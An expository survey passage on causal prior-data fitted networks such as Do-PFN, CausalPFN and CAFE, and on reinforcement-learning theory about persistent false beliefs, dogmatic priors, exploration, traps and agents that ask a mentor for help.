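If the prior treats the two directions alike, half of the simulated records with a correlation of 0.6 will come from models in which the dose affects severity. The network gets the best average score by giving each direction's answer a probability of one half. With enough capacity and training, its predictions approach the Bayesian average, although it never lists the models or calculates their weights.

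In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network in this way on millions of simulated causal models. The network has only 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card. They proved that the training minimises the average difference between the network's predictions and the true results of interventions in the simulated models. They stress that the network still cannot determine every effect. When an effect is not identifiable, the best possible prediction is spread over several values.

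Training is slow, but each new dataset then needs only one pass through the network. On a simulated factory dataset with 53 variables, CAFE took 0.12 seconds, while DiBS, which approximates the posterior from scratch for each dataset, took about 13 hours.

*CAFE* also tests how close such approximations come to the exact answer. In its example, a treatment, an outcome and a third variable have pairwise correlations of 0.5. Six causal graphs fit the records equally well, and a symmetric prior gives each a weight of one sixth. Suppose someone's treatment and outcome are both 1, and the question is what the outcome would have been with a treatment of −1. In three of the graphs, the outcome comes before the treatment in the causal order, so it stays at 1. It falls to 0 in two graphs and to one third in the other. The exact answer therefore puts 50% probability on 1, 33% on 0 and 17% on one third.

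With 1,000 records, the typical error in the average of this belief was 0.094 for CAFE, 0.142 for DiBS and 0.235 for DECI, another Bayesian method. A method that keeps a distribution over graphs can still estimate poorly if it gives them the wrong weights. DECI assigned a combined 93% probability to two graphs with too few causal links to reproduce the data, probably because its prior favours simple graphs.

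### What the networks assume

Choosing which causal models to simulate means choosing a prior, and developers disagree about how broad it should be. In *CausalPFN*, Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) simulated only models without hidden confounders. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM, which has a separate prior for each of three situations.

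| Network | Causal models in the prior | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | A wide variety, including some with hidden confounders | That the prior resembles reality |
| CausalPFN | Models in which the records contain every confounder | That there are no hidden confounders |
| CausalFM | One of three kinds: no hidden confounders, a recorded mediator, or an instrument | Which kind applies |

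A mediator is a variable through which the action affects the outcome. If the whole effect passes through it, and certain other conditions hold, a learner can use data on the mediator to estimate the effect despite a hidden confounder. An instrument, such as the subsidy in the earlier irrigation example, changes the action and affects the outcome only through the action.

Ma and colleagues object that Do-PFN's posterior may never settle on the true effect, however much data the network receives, because its prior includes models that the data cannot distinguish. They recommend that the user first draw on knowledge of the subject to establish which assumptions hold, then use a network to estimate the effect. But in the dose example, the records cannot reveal the direction, so the belief should stay split. Narrowing the prior makes the answer more precise without adding evidence, so the user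 needs an independent reason to narrow it. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) note in *Causal Foundation Models* that the assumption of no hidden confounders cannot be tested in practice.

*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compared the three networks on the same 40 simulated systems in four situations that differed only in which variables were visible. When an instrument was visible, CausalFM had the lowest error of all the methods tested. In the other three situations, the lowest error came from combining TabPFN, a network trained for ordinary prediction, with an explicit causal formula such as the doubly robust estimator.

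The researchers then changed the systems and checked whether the estimates changed as they should. Reversing the confounder's influence on the outcome leaves the treatment's effect the same, but CausalPFN's estimates changed noticeably. When the researchers doubled the treatment's effect, Do-PFN's estimates followed the change poorly. Some of these failures come from using a network in situations it wasn't trained for.

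The next table shows the mean squared error on four other datasets. The first two combine real personal data with simulated outcomes, and the records contain the confounders. The last two come from experiments that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. For these two, the outcome is earnings from before the offer, so the true effect is zero for everyone.

| Data | CausalPFN | Do-PFN | CausalFM | TabPFN with a doubly robust formula |
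|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIC 2016 | 3.2 | 31.5 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Job training (in millions) | 44 | 373 | 423 | 43 |
| Pennsylvania bonus | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.025 |
| Illinois bonus | 0.005 | 0.125 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

CausalPFN assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which is true of the first two datasets and may help explain why it beat the other two causal networks there. But CausalFM can make the same assumption and still did badly, so a correct assumption does not guarantee a good estimate. CausalFM's success with the bonuses is weak evidence by itself, because a program that always estimated zero would have scored perfectly.

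### Predicting one person's outcome

Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM estimate the effects of interventions, while CAFE estimates what would have happened in a particular case under a different treatment, given what did happen. CAFE was trained on simulated individuals from random causal graphs with 3 to 64 variables, with small random neural networks as the equations. Each individual had one outcome under the actual treatment and another under a different treatment with the same noise. CAFE learned to predict the second outcome from the individual's actual data and a set of other individuals' records.

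CAFE's prior assumes that every relevant variable is recorded and that each equation has an additive noise term. Under these assumptions, with unlimited records and some technical conditions, any remaining uncertainty about an individual's outcome comes only from not knowing the causal graph.

The developers compared CAFE with seven other methods on seven simulated problems in which unlimited data would reveal the graph. CAFE had the lowest error on six. On a problem with nine variables, its typical error was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for the best rival and 0.74 for repeating the actual outcome. On another, in which the treatment's effect depends on the product of two variables, every method did poorly. CAFE's error was 1.20, compared with 1.34 for the best rival and 1.37 for repeating the actual outcome. The answer was identifiable in both problems, so CAFE's large error on the second came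 from the limited data or from the network itself.

CAFE also did well on some problems that break its assumptions. In a simulated factory with 104 hidden variables, it had to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. It was right at least 98% of the time for each of two forces. For the stronger force, predicting no change from the actual result would have been right in only 7% to 12% of cases. However, these tests cover only a few of the ways reality could differ from the prior.

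A simpler approach is to add an estimate of the average effect to the person's actual outcome. In the dose example, reducing T from 1 to 0 lowers the predicted severity by 0.6, which gives the correct answer of 0.4 if the dose causes the severity. *CAFE* proves that this works for models with additive noise if the effect estimate is exact, the treatment affects none of the other variables used in the estimate, and the outcome does not cause the treatment. On one problem that meets these conditions, the adjustment reduced the error of a network related to CausalPFN from 0.58 to 0.04. On another, where the outcome causes the treatment, the error was still 0.45 after adjustment.

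### Learning both outcomes together

Do-PFN and CausalPFN learn from only one outcome for each simulated person, so they do not learn how a person's two potential outcomes are related. Real data cannot show this either, because nobody's record contains both outcomes. Even random assignment reveals only the distribution of each outcome separately. In the earlier coin models, for example, the correlation could be 1, −1 or 0, and no experiment could distinguish these cases.

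Suppose a treatment improves a health score by 5 points on average. With or without it, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If the correlation between a person's two scores is ρ, the variance of the effect across people is

10² + 10² − 2 × ρ × 10 × 10

The correlation doesn't change the average benefit, but it makes a large difference to how many people the treatment harms.

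| Correlation | Standard deviation of the effect | Share of people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 40% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | None |

Danisman, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks*, trained networks to predict each simulated person's factual and counterfactual outcomes together. A simulator can generate both outcomes with the same noise. Predicting pairs takes many more output cells than predicting single values, so the researchers made the cells up to 32 times wider to keep the amount of computation similar.

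The researchers compared the original networks with the jointly trained ones on simulated problems in which the two outcomes were related, using a score that penalises prediction intervals for being too wide or missing the true effect. On one set of problems, joint training improved the score by 55% to 77% for Do-PFN and for a similar network that can use partial knowledge of the causal graph. This was true even when the researchers gave the original networks the correct correlation. Joint training worsened CausalPFN's score on these problems, but improved it by 6% to 44% when both versions had cells of the same width.

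Joint training can also improve estimates of the average effect. When two outcomes share noise, the noise partly cancels in their difference, so the network can learn the effect from fewer simulated people. Joint training did not improve CausalPFN's estimates of the average effect because its training already removes most of this noise.

The learned correlation is still partly an assumption. Data can reduce the weight of causal models that fit badly, but among models that fit equally well, the prior determines which correlation the network predicts. In one of the simulated test sets, the correlation was close to 1 wherever the researchers could calculate it.

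A test on real twins gives some evidence that the simulated correlations are realistic. The networks predicted one twin's outcome from the other's. Joint training reduced the mean squared error by 22% to 48%, compared with original networks that used correlations drawn at random from the range the data allowed. The original networks did as well only when most of the drawn correlations were close to the 0.5 to 0.7 reported for these twins. But two outcomes of the same person might be more strongly related than the outcomes of two twins.

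### When the truth lies outside the prior

Bayesian updating can only redistribute belief among the models in the prior. In the dose example, a learner whose prior contains only models in which the dose affects severity will be certain that the patient's severity would have been 0.4. If physicians chose the dose in response to severity, the correct value is 1, and no number of records would correct the learner's error.

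To measure this problem, a second version of CAFE was trained on a narrower prior. In every simulated model, the treatment directly affected only the outcome, as in the standard setting without hidden confounders. The table compares the typical errors of the two versions.

| Problem | Does the narrow prior cover it? | Broad prior | Narrow prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment is one of two causes of the outcome | Yes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
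| Nine variables, several of them confounders | Yes | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Treatment and outcome both affect a third variable | No | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Outcome causes the treatment | No | 0.00 | 1.20 |

The narrow prior helped slightly when it was right but did much more harm when it was wrong. In the last problem, changing the treatment has no effect on the outcome, so the correct prediction was the actual outcome. The second version was not trained on any model of this kind, and it predicted large changes.

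More data can make a learner more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a learner assumes there are no hidden confounders and receives the server records without the load. It concludes from the raw failure rates that restarts raise the failure rate by 6 percentage points, when they actually lower it by 15. Its 95% interval is roughly 0 to 12 points with 1,000 cases and about 5.4 to 6.6 with 100,000 cases in the same proportions.

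### Can we trust the stated uncertainty?

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Robertson and colleagues found that Do-PFN was slightly underconfident on simulated problems with identifiable effects. On problems with a hidden confounder, its predictions were more spread out, and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should.

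These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated models much like those used in training. An exact Bayesian is well calibrated on average over models drawn from its own prior, but this is little evidence that it will be well calibrated in a single real situation. If a hospital asks about 1,000 patients in the dose example, the learner will assign a probability of one half each time to the claim that a lower dose would have helped. Either the drug worsens symptoms or it does not, so the errors will all be in the same direction and will not cancel out.

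Few guarantees exist about how the networks behave on a particular real dataset. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) reports that research on the earlier causal networks at best established consistency, meaning that estimates approach the true value as the data grow. Consistency depends on the network's causal assumptions being true, and it does not imply that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

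### When are bounds better than a posterior?

Without data on the load, the server records are consistent with failure rates of 17% to 67% for always restarting and 14% to 64% for never restarting. The first rate is 17% + 0.5 × q, where q is the unknown fraction of cases without a restart that would have failed with one. The second depends on the unknown fraction of restarted cases that would have failed without a restart.

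One Bayesian might spread its belief about both unknown rates evenly from 0 to 100%. It would expect a failure rate of 42% from always restarting and 39% from never restarting, so it would never restart the server. Another might spread its belief about q evenly from 0 to 40% and agree with the first about everything else. It would expect a failure rate of 27% from always restarting, so it would always restart. The second choice is better, because the true failure rates are 25% from always restarting and 40% from never restarting. But the records cannot show this, and more records of the same kind would not bring the two Bayesians closer to agreement. The overlapping ranges show that the choice depends on something the records do not contain.

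A posterior can give valid bounds only if the prior gives some probability to every model that fits the data. The second Bayesian's prior rules out some of these models, so its range for always restarting is 17% to 37% instead of 17% to 67%. Even with a broad enough prior, the bounds are the ends of the whole posterior, because a 95% interval leaves out some possible values.

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* describes a prior that is broad enough when every variable has a finite number of values. For example, with two treatments and two outcomes, a patient can respond in four ways: recover with either treatment, with neither, only with the first, or only with the second. Combining these with the treatment received gives eight types of patient. However complicated the hidden confounders are, they have the same effect as some mixture of the eight types. A prior that gives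 some probability to every mixture therefore covers every possible form of hidden confounding.

A network trained on such a prior performed well on problems with two yes-or-no variables. With 400 records, its ranges contained the true value in essentially every run. They were 0.63 wide on average, the same as those from a sampling method, but the network computed them in 25 milliseconds instead of 1.5 seconds. Larger problems will be much harder, because an outcome that depends on just five yes-or-no variables can respond to them in about 4 billion ways.

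Bounds are most useful when a mistake would be serious and nobody can justify one prior over another. For example, an agent could take an action only if the worst result within the bounds is acceptable. To choose between actions whose ranges overlap, it needs a further basis, such as a posterior. The agent can test how much the choice depends on the prior by repeating the calculation with several priors.

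## When do false beliefs about untaken actions go uncorrected?

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. Researchers call such options arms, after the levers of slot machines. Arm A always pays 0.5. The agent has never tried arm B. It thinks there is a 5% chance that B always pays 1 and a 95% chance that B always pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round counts for 10% less than the one before, so always choosing A is worth

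0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5

A single trial of B would show which case holds, and the agent could return to A if B paid nothing. The trial is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 4.775

The agent therefore stays with A. B actually pays 1, so the agent earns half of what it could, forever. Its calculation is correct, and every reward it receives matches its prediction. Arm A pays 0.5 whether B is good or bad, so playing A never changes the agent's 5% belief.

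A more patient agent would try the other action and find out whether its belief is correct. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trial is worth 52.025, compared with 50 for staying with A. The break-even point is a discount factor of about 0.947.

Now suppose that the 95% case is a trap, a state of lasting loss that an agent cannot leave. If B is bad, trying it once brings a reward of 0 in that round and every later one.

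| Discount factor | Always A | Try B, with a way back | Try B, which may be a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.775 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 52.025 | 5 |

Being more patient no longer makes the agent more willing to try B. Whatever its discount factor, it will try B only if it thinks B is more likely to be good than bad.

Exploration means taking an action to learn its result. An agent may explore at first and then stop too early. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent's prior gives a 50% chance that the second action never yields a reward and a 25% chance that it does so from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying this action once at the start is worth 5.875, compared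 with 5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never yield a reward. Another try is then worth at most 4.55, which is less than 5, so the agent stops trying the action, even if the rewards begin in round 101.

### Dogmatic priors

In these examples the agent's prior includes the truth, so the problem differs from that of a learner who has ruled the truth out. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that even the broadest possible prior does not prevent this problem. The paper studied AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study what a Bayesian agent could achieve with unlimited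 computation.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale values to the same range, so a value of 0.3 is like earning 0.3 in every round. They start with a universal prior ξ and any policy π that a computer could follow, however foolish. Then they build a new prior:

1. They define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π.
2. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays 0 forever. They call this hell.
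3. They mix the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

The new prior is still universal, because it contains ξ. As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards. If it departs, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 otherwise, so departing is worth at most

(1 ÷ (1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε ÷ (1 + ε)) × 1, which is less than ε

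Leike and Hutter prove that whenever the agent expects π to earn more than ε, following π is its only optimal action. With ε = 0.05, the agent will keep following any policy that it expects to earn more than 0.05 a round. They call the agent's prior dogmatic because fear of hell makes the agent conform to π as if to an ideology.

Observations never weaken this belief. Since ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens while the agent follows π, Bayes' rule never shifts weight between them. With ε = 0.05, the agent starts out 95% sure of ν and is still 95% sure after a billion rounds.

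The loss of reward can be large. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy π predicts every third bit correctly. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. In a problem like the two-armed one, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on any arm whose reward is above zero. The same construction works for other Bayesian agents if we can reweight their priors freely.

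There are exceptions. An agent that considers only the next reward has no reason to avoid actions that might lead to hell, and AIXI does learn to predict sequences in that case. A Bayesian agent also learns to act optimally if it looks further ahead over time and its prior contains only environments of a standard type in which every state is reachable from every other, so that no action can trap it in hell.

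Leike and Hutter consider the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they could not find a principle that excludes it. A universal prior usually favours environments with short programs, but which programs are short depends on the programming language. One could require a prior to stay close to some reference prior, but the reference would then need justifying. The dogmatic prior is also not very far from the prior it was built from, since with ε = 0.05 every environment keeps at least a fortieth of its original weight. False beliefs can also persist without a contrived prior, as they did for the agent with two arms, which had only a pessimistic guess and some impatience.

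### Does evidence wash out priors?

A common defence of Bayesian methods is that the choice of prior hardly matters in the long run, because people with different priors will come to agree as evidence accumulates. Theorems support this claim, and Cohen and Hutter (2020) proved a strong version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their result concerns the group formed by adding a learner's models, most probable first, until together they hold a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. If the true model had any prior probability, every model in this group eventually makes nearly the same predictions as the true one about everything still to come.

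For an agent, "everything still to come" means what it will observe if it keeps acting as it does now. In the two-armed example, both of the agent's models predict the rewards from A perfectly from the first round on, but they still disagree completely about B.

The claim is therefore true of an agent's beliefs about the path it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, even with a dogmatic prior. As with the clinic's two treatments, an agent can learn about one action from another only if its hypotheses link the two. Without such a link, it can predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still be wrong about every alternative it rejected.

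### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

AIXI treats its actions as interventions from outside the world it is predicting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that count themselves as part of the world they predict. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an agent's choice can be evidence about other things, such as what a similar agent will choose.

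Meulemans and colleagues proved that this extra source of evidence need not correct more false beliefs. In any environment with several agents, whatever deterministic policy each agent follows, there are beliefs under which every agent's policy is the best one available to it and nothing any agent observes contradicts its beliefs. This is true even if the policies are to do nothing at all. As before, an agent gets evidence only from the actions it takes, so its belief about what a different choice would indicate also goes untested.

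The proposition shows that such beliefs exist but does not show that a reasonable prior would lead to them. It also relies on the agents not knowing how rewards work. Meulemans and colleagues contrast it with an earlier result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and see every move. In these games, if players do not treat their own actions as evidence, correct beliefs could sustain any pattern of play that false beliefs can. Knowing the payoffs rules out imaginary hells. The guarantee does not hold for agents that do treat their own actions as evidence.

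A false belief about an untaken action can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one of the paper's examples, two conventional Bayesian agents play this game repeatedly, and each gives substantial prior weight to the hypothesis that its opponent's move always copies its own. Both cooperate, and each sees what the hypothesis predicts. If one defected, it would discover that the other had cooperated anyway. Because neither defects, the false belief goes uncorrected, and both keep earning more than two agents with correct beliefs would.

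### Self-confirming beliefs in games and causal models

Economists call this situation a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced in 1993. Each player's strategy is best given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are right about everything the player sees. But they can be wrong about how others would respond to a move that nobody makes. For example, a shop may keep its price at 10 because it believes that a rival would not follow an increase to 12. If the rival would follow, both shops earn less than they could, without seeing any sign of it.

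False beliefs about untaken actions can persist even when an agent has no opponent. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models a single agent who is unsure which structural causal model is true. An action and a set of beliefs form a steady state if the action is optimal given the beliefs and its results leave the beliefs unchanged. In the paper's example, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each time, as both the tribe's model and the true model predict. The tribe could tell the two models apart only by skipping the ritual, which it believes would be disastrous.

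By contrast, in a story about colonial India, a governor offers a bounty for dead cobras, and the number of snakes goes up because people start breeding them to collect it. The governor's causal model was also wrong, but acting on it exposed the error. Whether a false model survives depends less on how wrong it is than on whether it correctly predicts the outcome of the action it leads someone to take.

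Halpern and colleagues proved that an agent always reaches a steady state, though possibly one with false beliefs, when outcomes are not random and its initial beliefs allow for the true model. With random outcomes, it may never settle. Suppose the agent is sure that one of two actions succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but does not know which. Both actually succeed 50% of the time. Whichever action it keeps taking eventually looks like the worse one, so it switches between them forever.

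The paper also describes an agent that knows its list of models may be incomplete and values being surprised. This makes unfamiliar actions more attractive, but mainly when familiar ones yield little reward. An agent with a dogmatic prior likewise tries something new only when it expects little reward from π.

### Learners that always choose what looks best

Many programs and people take whichever action looks best so far, without calculating what a trial would teach them. This is called greedy choice. Suppose action A succeeds 50% of the time and action B 60%, and a greedy learner tries each once. There is a 20% chance that A succeeds and B fails (0.5 × 0.4). B's average is then 0 and A's will stay above 0, so the learner never tries B again.

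More initial trials make this accident very rare. With ten trials of each arm, the chance that B fails every time is about one in ten thousand. But B can also fall behind without failing every time, and *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that greedy learners get stuck on the worse arm much more often than such extreme cases would suggest. Its motivating example is customers who read all the earlier reviews of two products and buy the one that looks better, since nobody wants to try the worse-looking product just to inform later customers.

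The usual measure of such losses is regret, the total reward a learner gives up compared with always taking the best action. Because greedy customers may stay with the worse product forever, their expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. With a good exploration method, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that Bayesian customers, who choose by their posterior beliefs, can also make lasting mistakes, even if the true quality of the products is drawn from their prior. Pessimistic customers do no better. Optimistic customers, who judge each product by the top of its plausible range, make lasting mistakes less often, and a small share of them helps everyone else. Earlier research found that greedy choice can work well when customers' needs differ enough to lead them to try both products.

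### Ways of exploring

A simple remedy is to act at random some of the time. In the two-arm example, an agent that picks an arm at random in 1% of rounds will try B after about 200 rounds on average, and it loses very little in the meantime. Random choices are much less effective when a discovery requires a sequence of unusual actions. If the agent has a 5% chance of taking each necessary step, its chance of taking ten in a row is about one in ten trillion. Cohen and colleagues add that if exploration becomes rarer over time, the agent may miss opportunities that also become rarer.

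Thompson sampling directs exploration towards actions that might be good. The agent draws one model at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a while, then draws again. If the agent with two arms draws a new model each round, it has a 5% chance of drawing the one in which B's reward is 1, so it tries B after about 20 rounds on average. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that if the prior is a list of environments that includes the true one, the expected gap between the agent's policy and the best policy from its current position shrinks to zero. A dogmatic prior only delays this, because the agent will sooner or later draw a model without the hell, but the theorem puts no limit on the delay.

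A third approach is to calculate what the information is worth, as the agent did at the start of this section. This avoids pointless trials, but the calculation has to cover everything the agent might learn and how it would then act. *EUBRL* (2025) describes full planning of this kind as typically intractable. A common shortcut is to plan as if beliefs will never change, but this makes information worthless, so even the patient agent would never try B. The full calculation, when possible, still depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that it often fails to overcome a false belief that an action would be catastrophic.

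Some agents therefore seek information for its own sake. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If Inq does not look too far ahead, it eventually acts optimally from wherever it is, in every computable environment. The agent with two arms would gain about 0.29 bits of information on average from trying B, whether a bad B is harmless or a trap.

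| Method | When does the agent first try B? | If B may be a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation, discount factor 0.9 | Never | Never |
| Full calculation, discount factor 0.99 | At once | Never |
| Random choice in 1% of rounds | After about 200 rounds | The same |
| Thompson sampling | After about 20 rounds | The same |
| BayesExp | When its threshold falls below 0.29 bits | The same |

The methods that reliably correct the false belief do not account for the danger of trying B. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws a model at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if that model were certain. It will try B even when, by the agent's own beliefs, trying B is worth 0.5 and staying with A is worth 5.

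### Why no agent can learn everything safely by itself

In two possible worlds, action A gives a reward of 0.5 every round. In the good world, action B always gives 1. In the bad world, B is a trap, and trying it once reduces every later reward to 0. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it tries B, so the probability q that it ever tries B is also the same. In the good world, it loses 0.5 a round if it never tries B, so its average long-run loss is at least 0.5 × (1 − q). In the bad world, it loses 0.5 a round after trying B, so its average long-run loss is 0.5 × q. These two amounts add up to 0.5, so in at least one of the worlds the average long-run loss is at least 0.25 a round.

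For this reason, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no agent can keep its average regret close to zero in every environment. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling can do so if the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Much of reinforcement learning theory makes a similar assumption, which is reasonable for a program that practises in a simulator and can start again, but not for one that controls a car.

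Without that assumption, theorists often settle for asymptotic optimality, which means eventually acting as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up. This allows an agent to walk into a trap, since every policy is equally good once it is there. Cohen and colleagues showed that the weaker goal is dangerous too. Their argument goes like this:

1. Take any plan that the agent has carried out a certain number of times, such as 50.
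2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but pays the maximum reward forever after the 51st time.
3. An agent that is sure to become optimal in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, so it must try the plan again. The same is true after 51 times, and after any other number.
4. The agent therefore tries every plan again and again. If one of these has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.7%.

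The paper concludes that such an agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning unable to reach the situations in which it could be destroyed. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could never be sure that he couldn't.

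The theorem applies only to agents that must succeed in every computable environment. A designer who knows that some environments are impossible can build that knowledge into the prior. An agent that accepts that it may never find the best policy can stop exploring, as AIXI may do. But information about which untried actions are safe has to come from a source other than the agent's own trials.

### Asking a mentor

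One source of such information is a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose actions on the agent's behalf. The mentor need not recognise every danger, only act safely when it is in control. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that combines a mentor with pessimism, which programs that learn from fixed records also use. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It takes its most probable models until they hold a share β of its posterior, such as 95%.
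2. It finds the policy whose worst result among these models is best.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
4. If this estimate beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent sees the results of both and comes to favour the one that yields more reward.

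The safety guarantee uses the same kind of model as the dogmatic prior. Consider any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world until the event happens and then pays nothing forever. As long as the event has not happened, no observation counts against this model relative to the true one. If the model is in the group that the agent considers, the agent will avoid causing the event or hand control to the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

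(1 − β) ÷ (prior probability of that model)

If the model has a prior probability of 1%, for example, β must be 99.99% to keep this risk below 1%. Nobody has to describe the accident in advance, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. So the belief that kept AIXI following a foolish policy becomes a safeguard when the policy comes from a trustworthy mentor.

This agent is a theoretical ideal whose calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models, and the theorems do not establish how long it takes to match the mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested a related agent, Mentee, which asks for help more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In a simple simulated environment with traps, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and agents that explore for themselves.

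*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design with a known rate of learning. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very large loss. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects them to continue where it has experience, but it still believes that anything new might bring the loss. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls too low, and also at random times, less often as time goes on. The share of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor approaches zero, and the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple event unless a mentor has triggered it first.

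Under the theorem's schedule, mentors would have to keep making many of the choices for a long time. At the millionth step, the agent starts a period of mentor control with a probability of 1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still be making about 70% of the choices. Around the billionth step, they would be making about a quarter.

An agent with a mentor can still cause a catastrophe if it cannot tell when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that must avoid irreparable mistakes. A small average error is not good enough for these agents, since one with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks less and less often is almost certain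 to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

Plaut and colleagues get a better result by adding two assumptions. The first is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, their algorithm's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this idea with an agent that acts on its own in familiar situations and asks for help in others.

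These guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, not that of the best possible policy. If the mentor knows that B gives a reward of 1 and chooses it, the agent will learn to choose it too. But a cautious agent will probably never try B if its mentor never has.

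## What goes wrong when an agent reasons about its own choice?

The agents in the previous section held false beliefs about actions they had not taken because they had no evidence about those actions. An agent can also go wrong if it can work out what it is going to do. Supposing that it does something else then contradicts what it knows, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

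### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares a "dualistic" agent, Alexei, with an "embedded" agent, Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. Because he is not part of the game, he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures and ask what any sequence of presses would produce. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. Her choice is itself a fact about that world, and only one of her possible choices will ever happen.

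AIXI is dualistic, meaning it treats the agent as separate from its environment. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's prior excludes any world that contains a second AIXI, because no computer could simulate such a world. One simple repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proves that this version can fail even in a world that only repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, it never settles on the right prediction. These sequences are a worst case, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one. Rescaling this version's predicted probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic world.

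It is also unclear what the agent should be predicting. A program without randomness can give only one output for a given input, so asking what would happen if it gave a different one is like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 57. Researchers call this kind of question a logical counterfactual. The theory of closest possible worlds does not help, because the supposition is false in every possible world.

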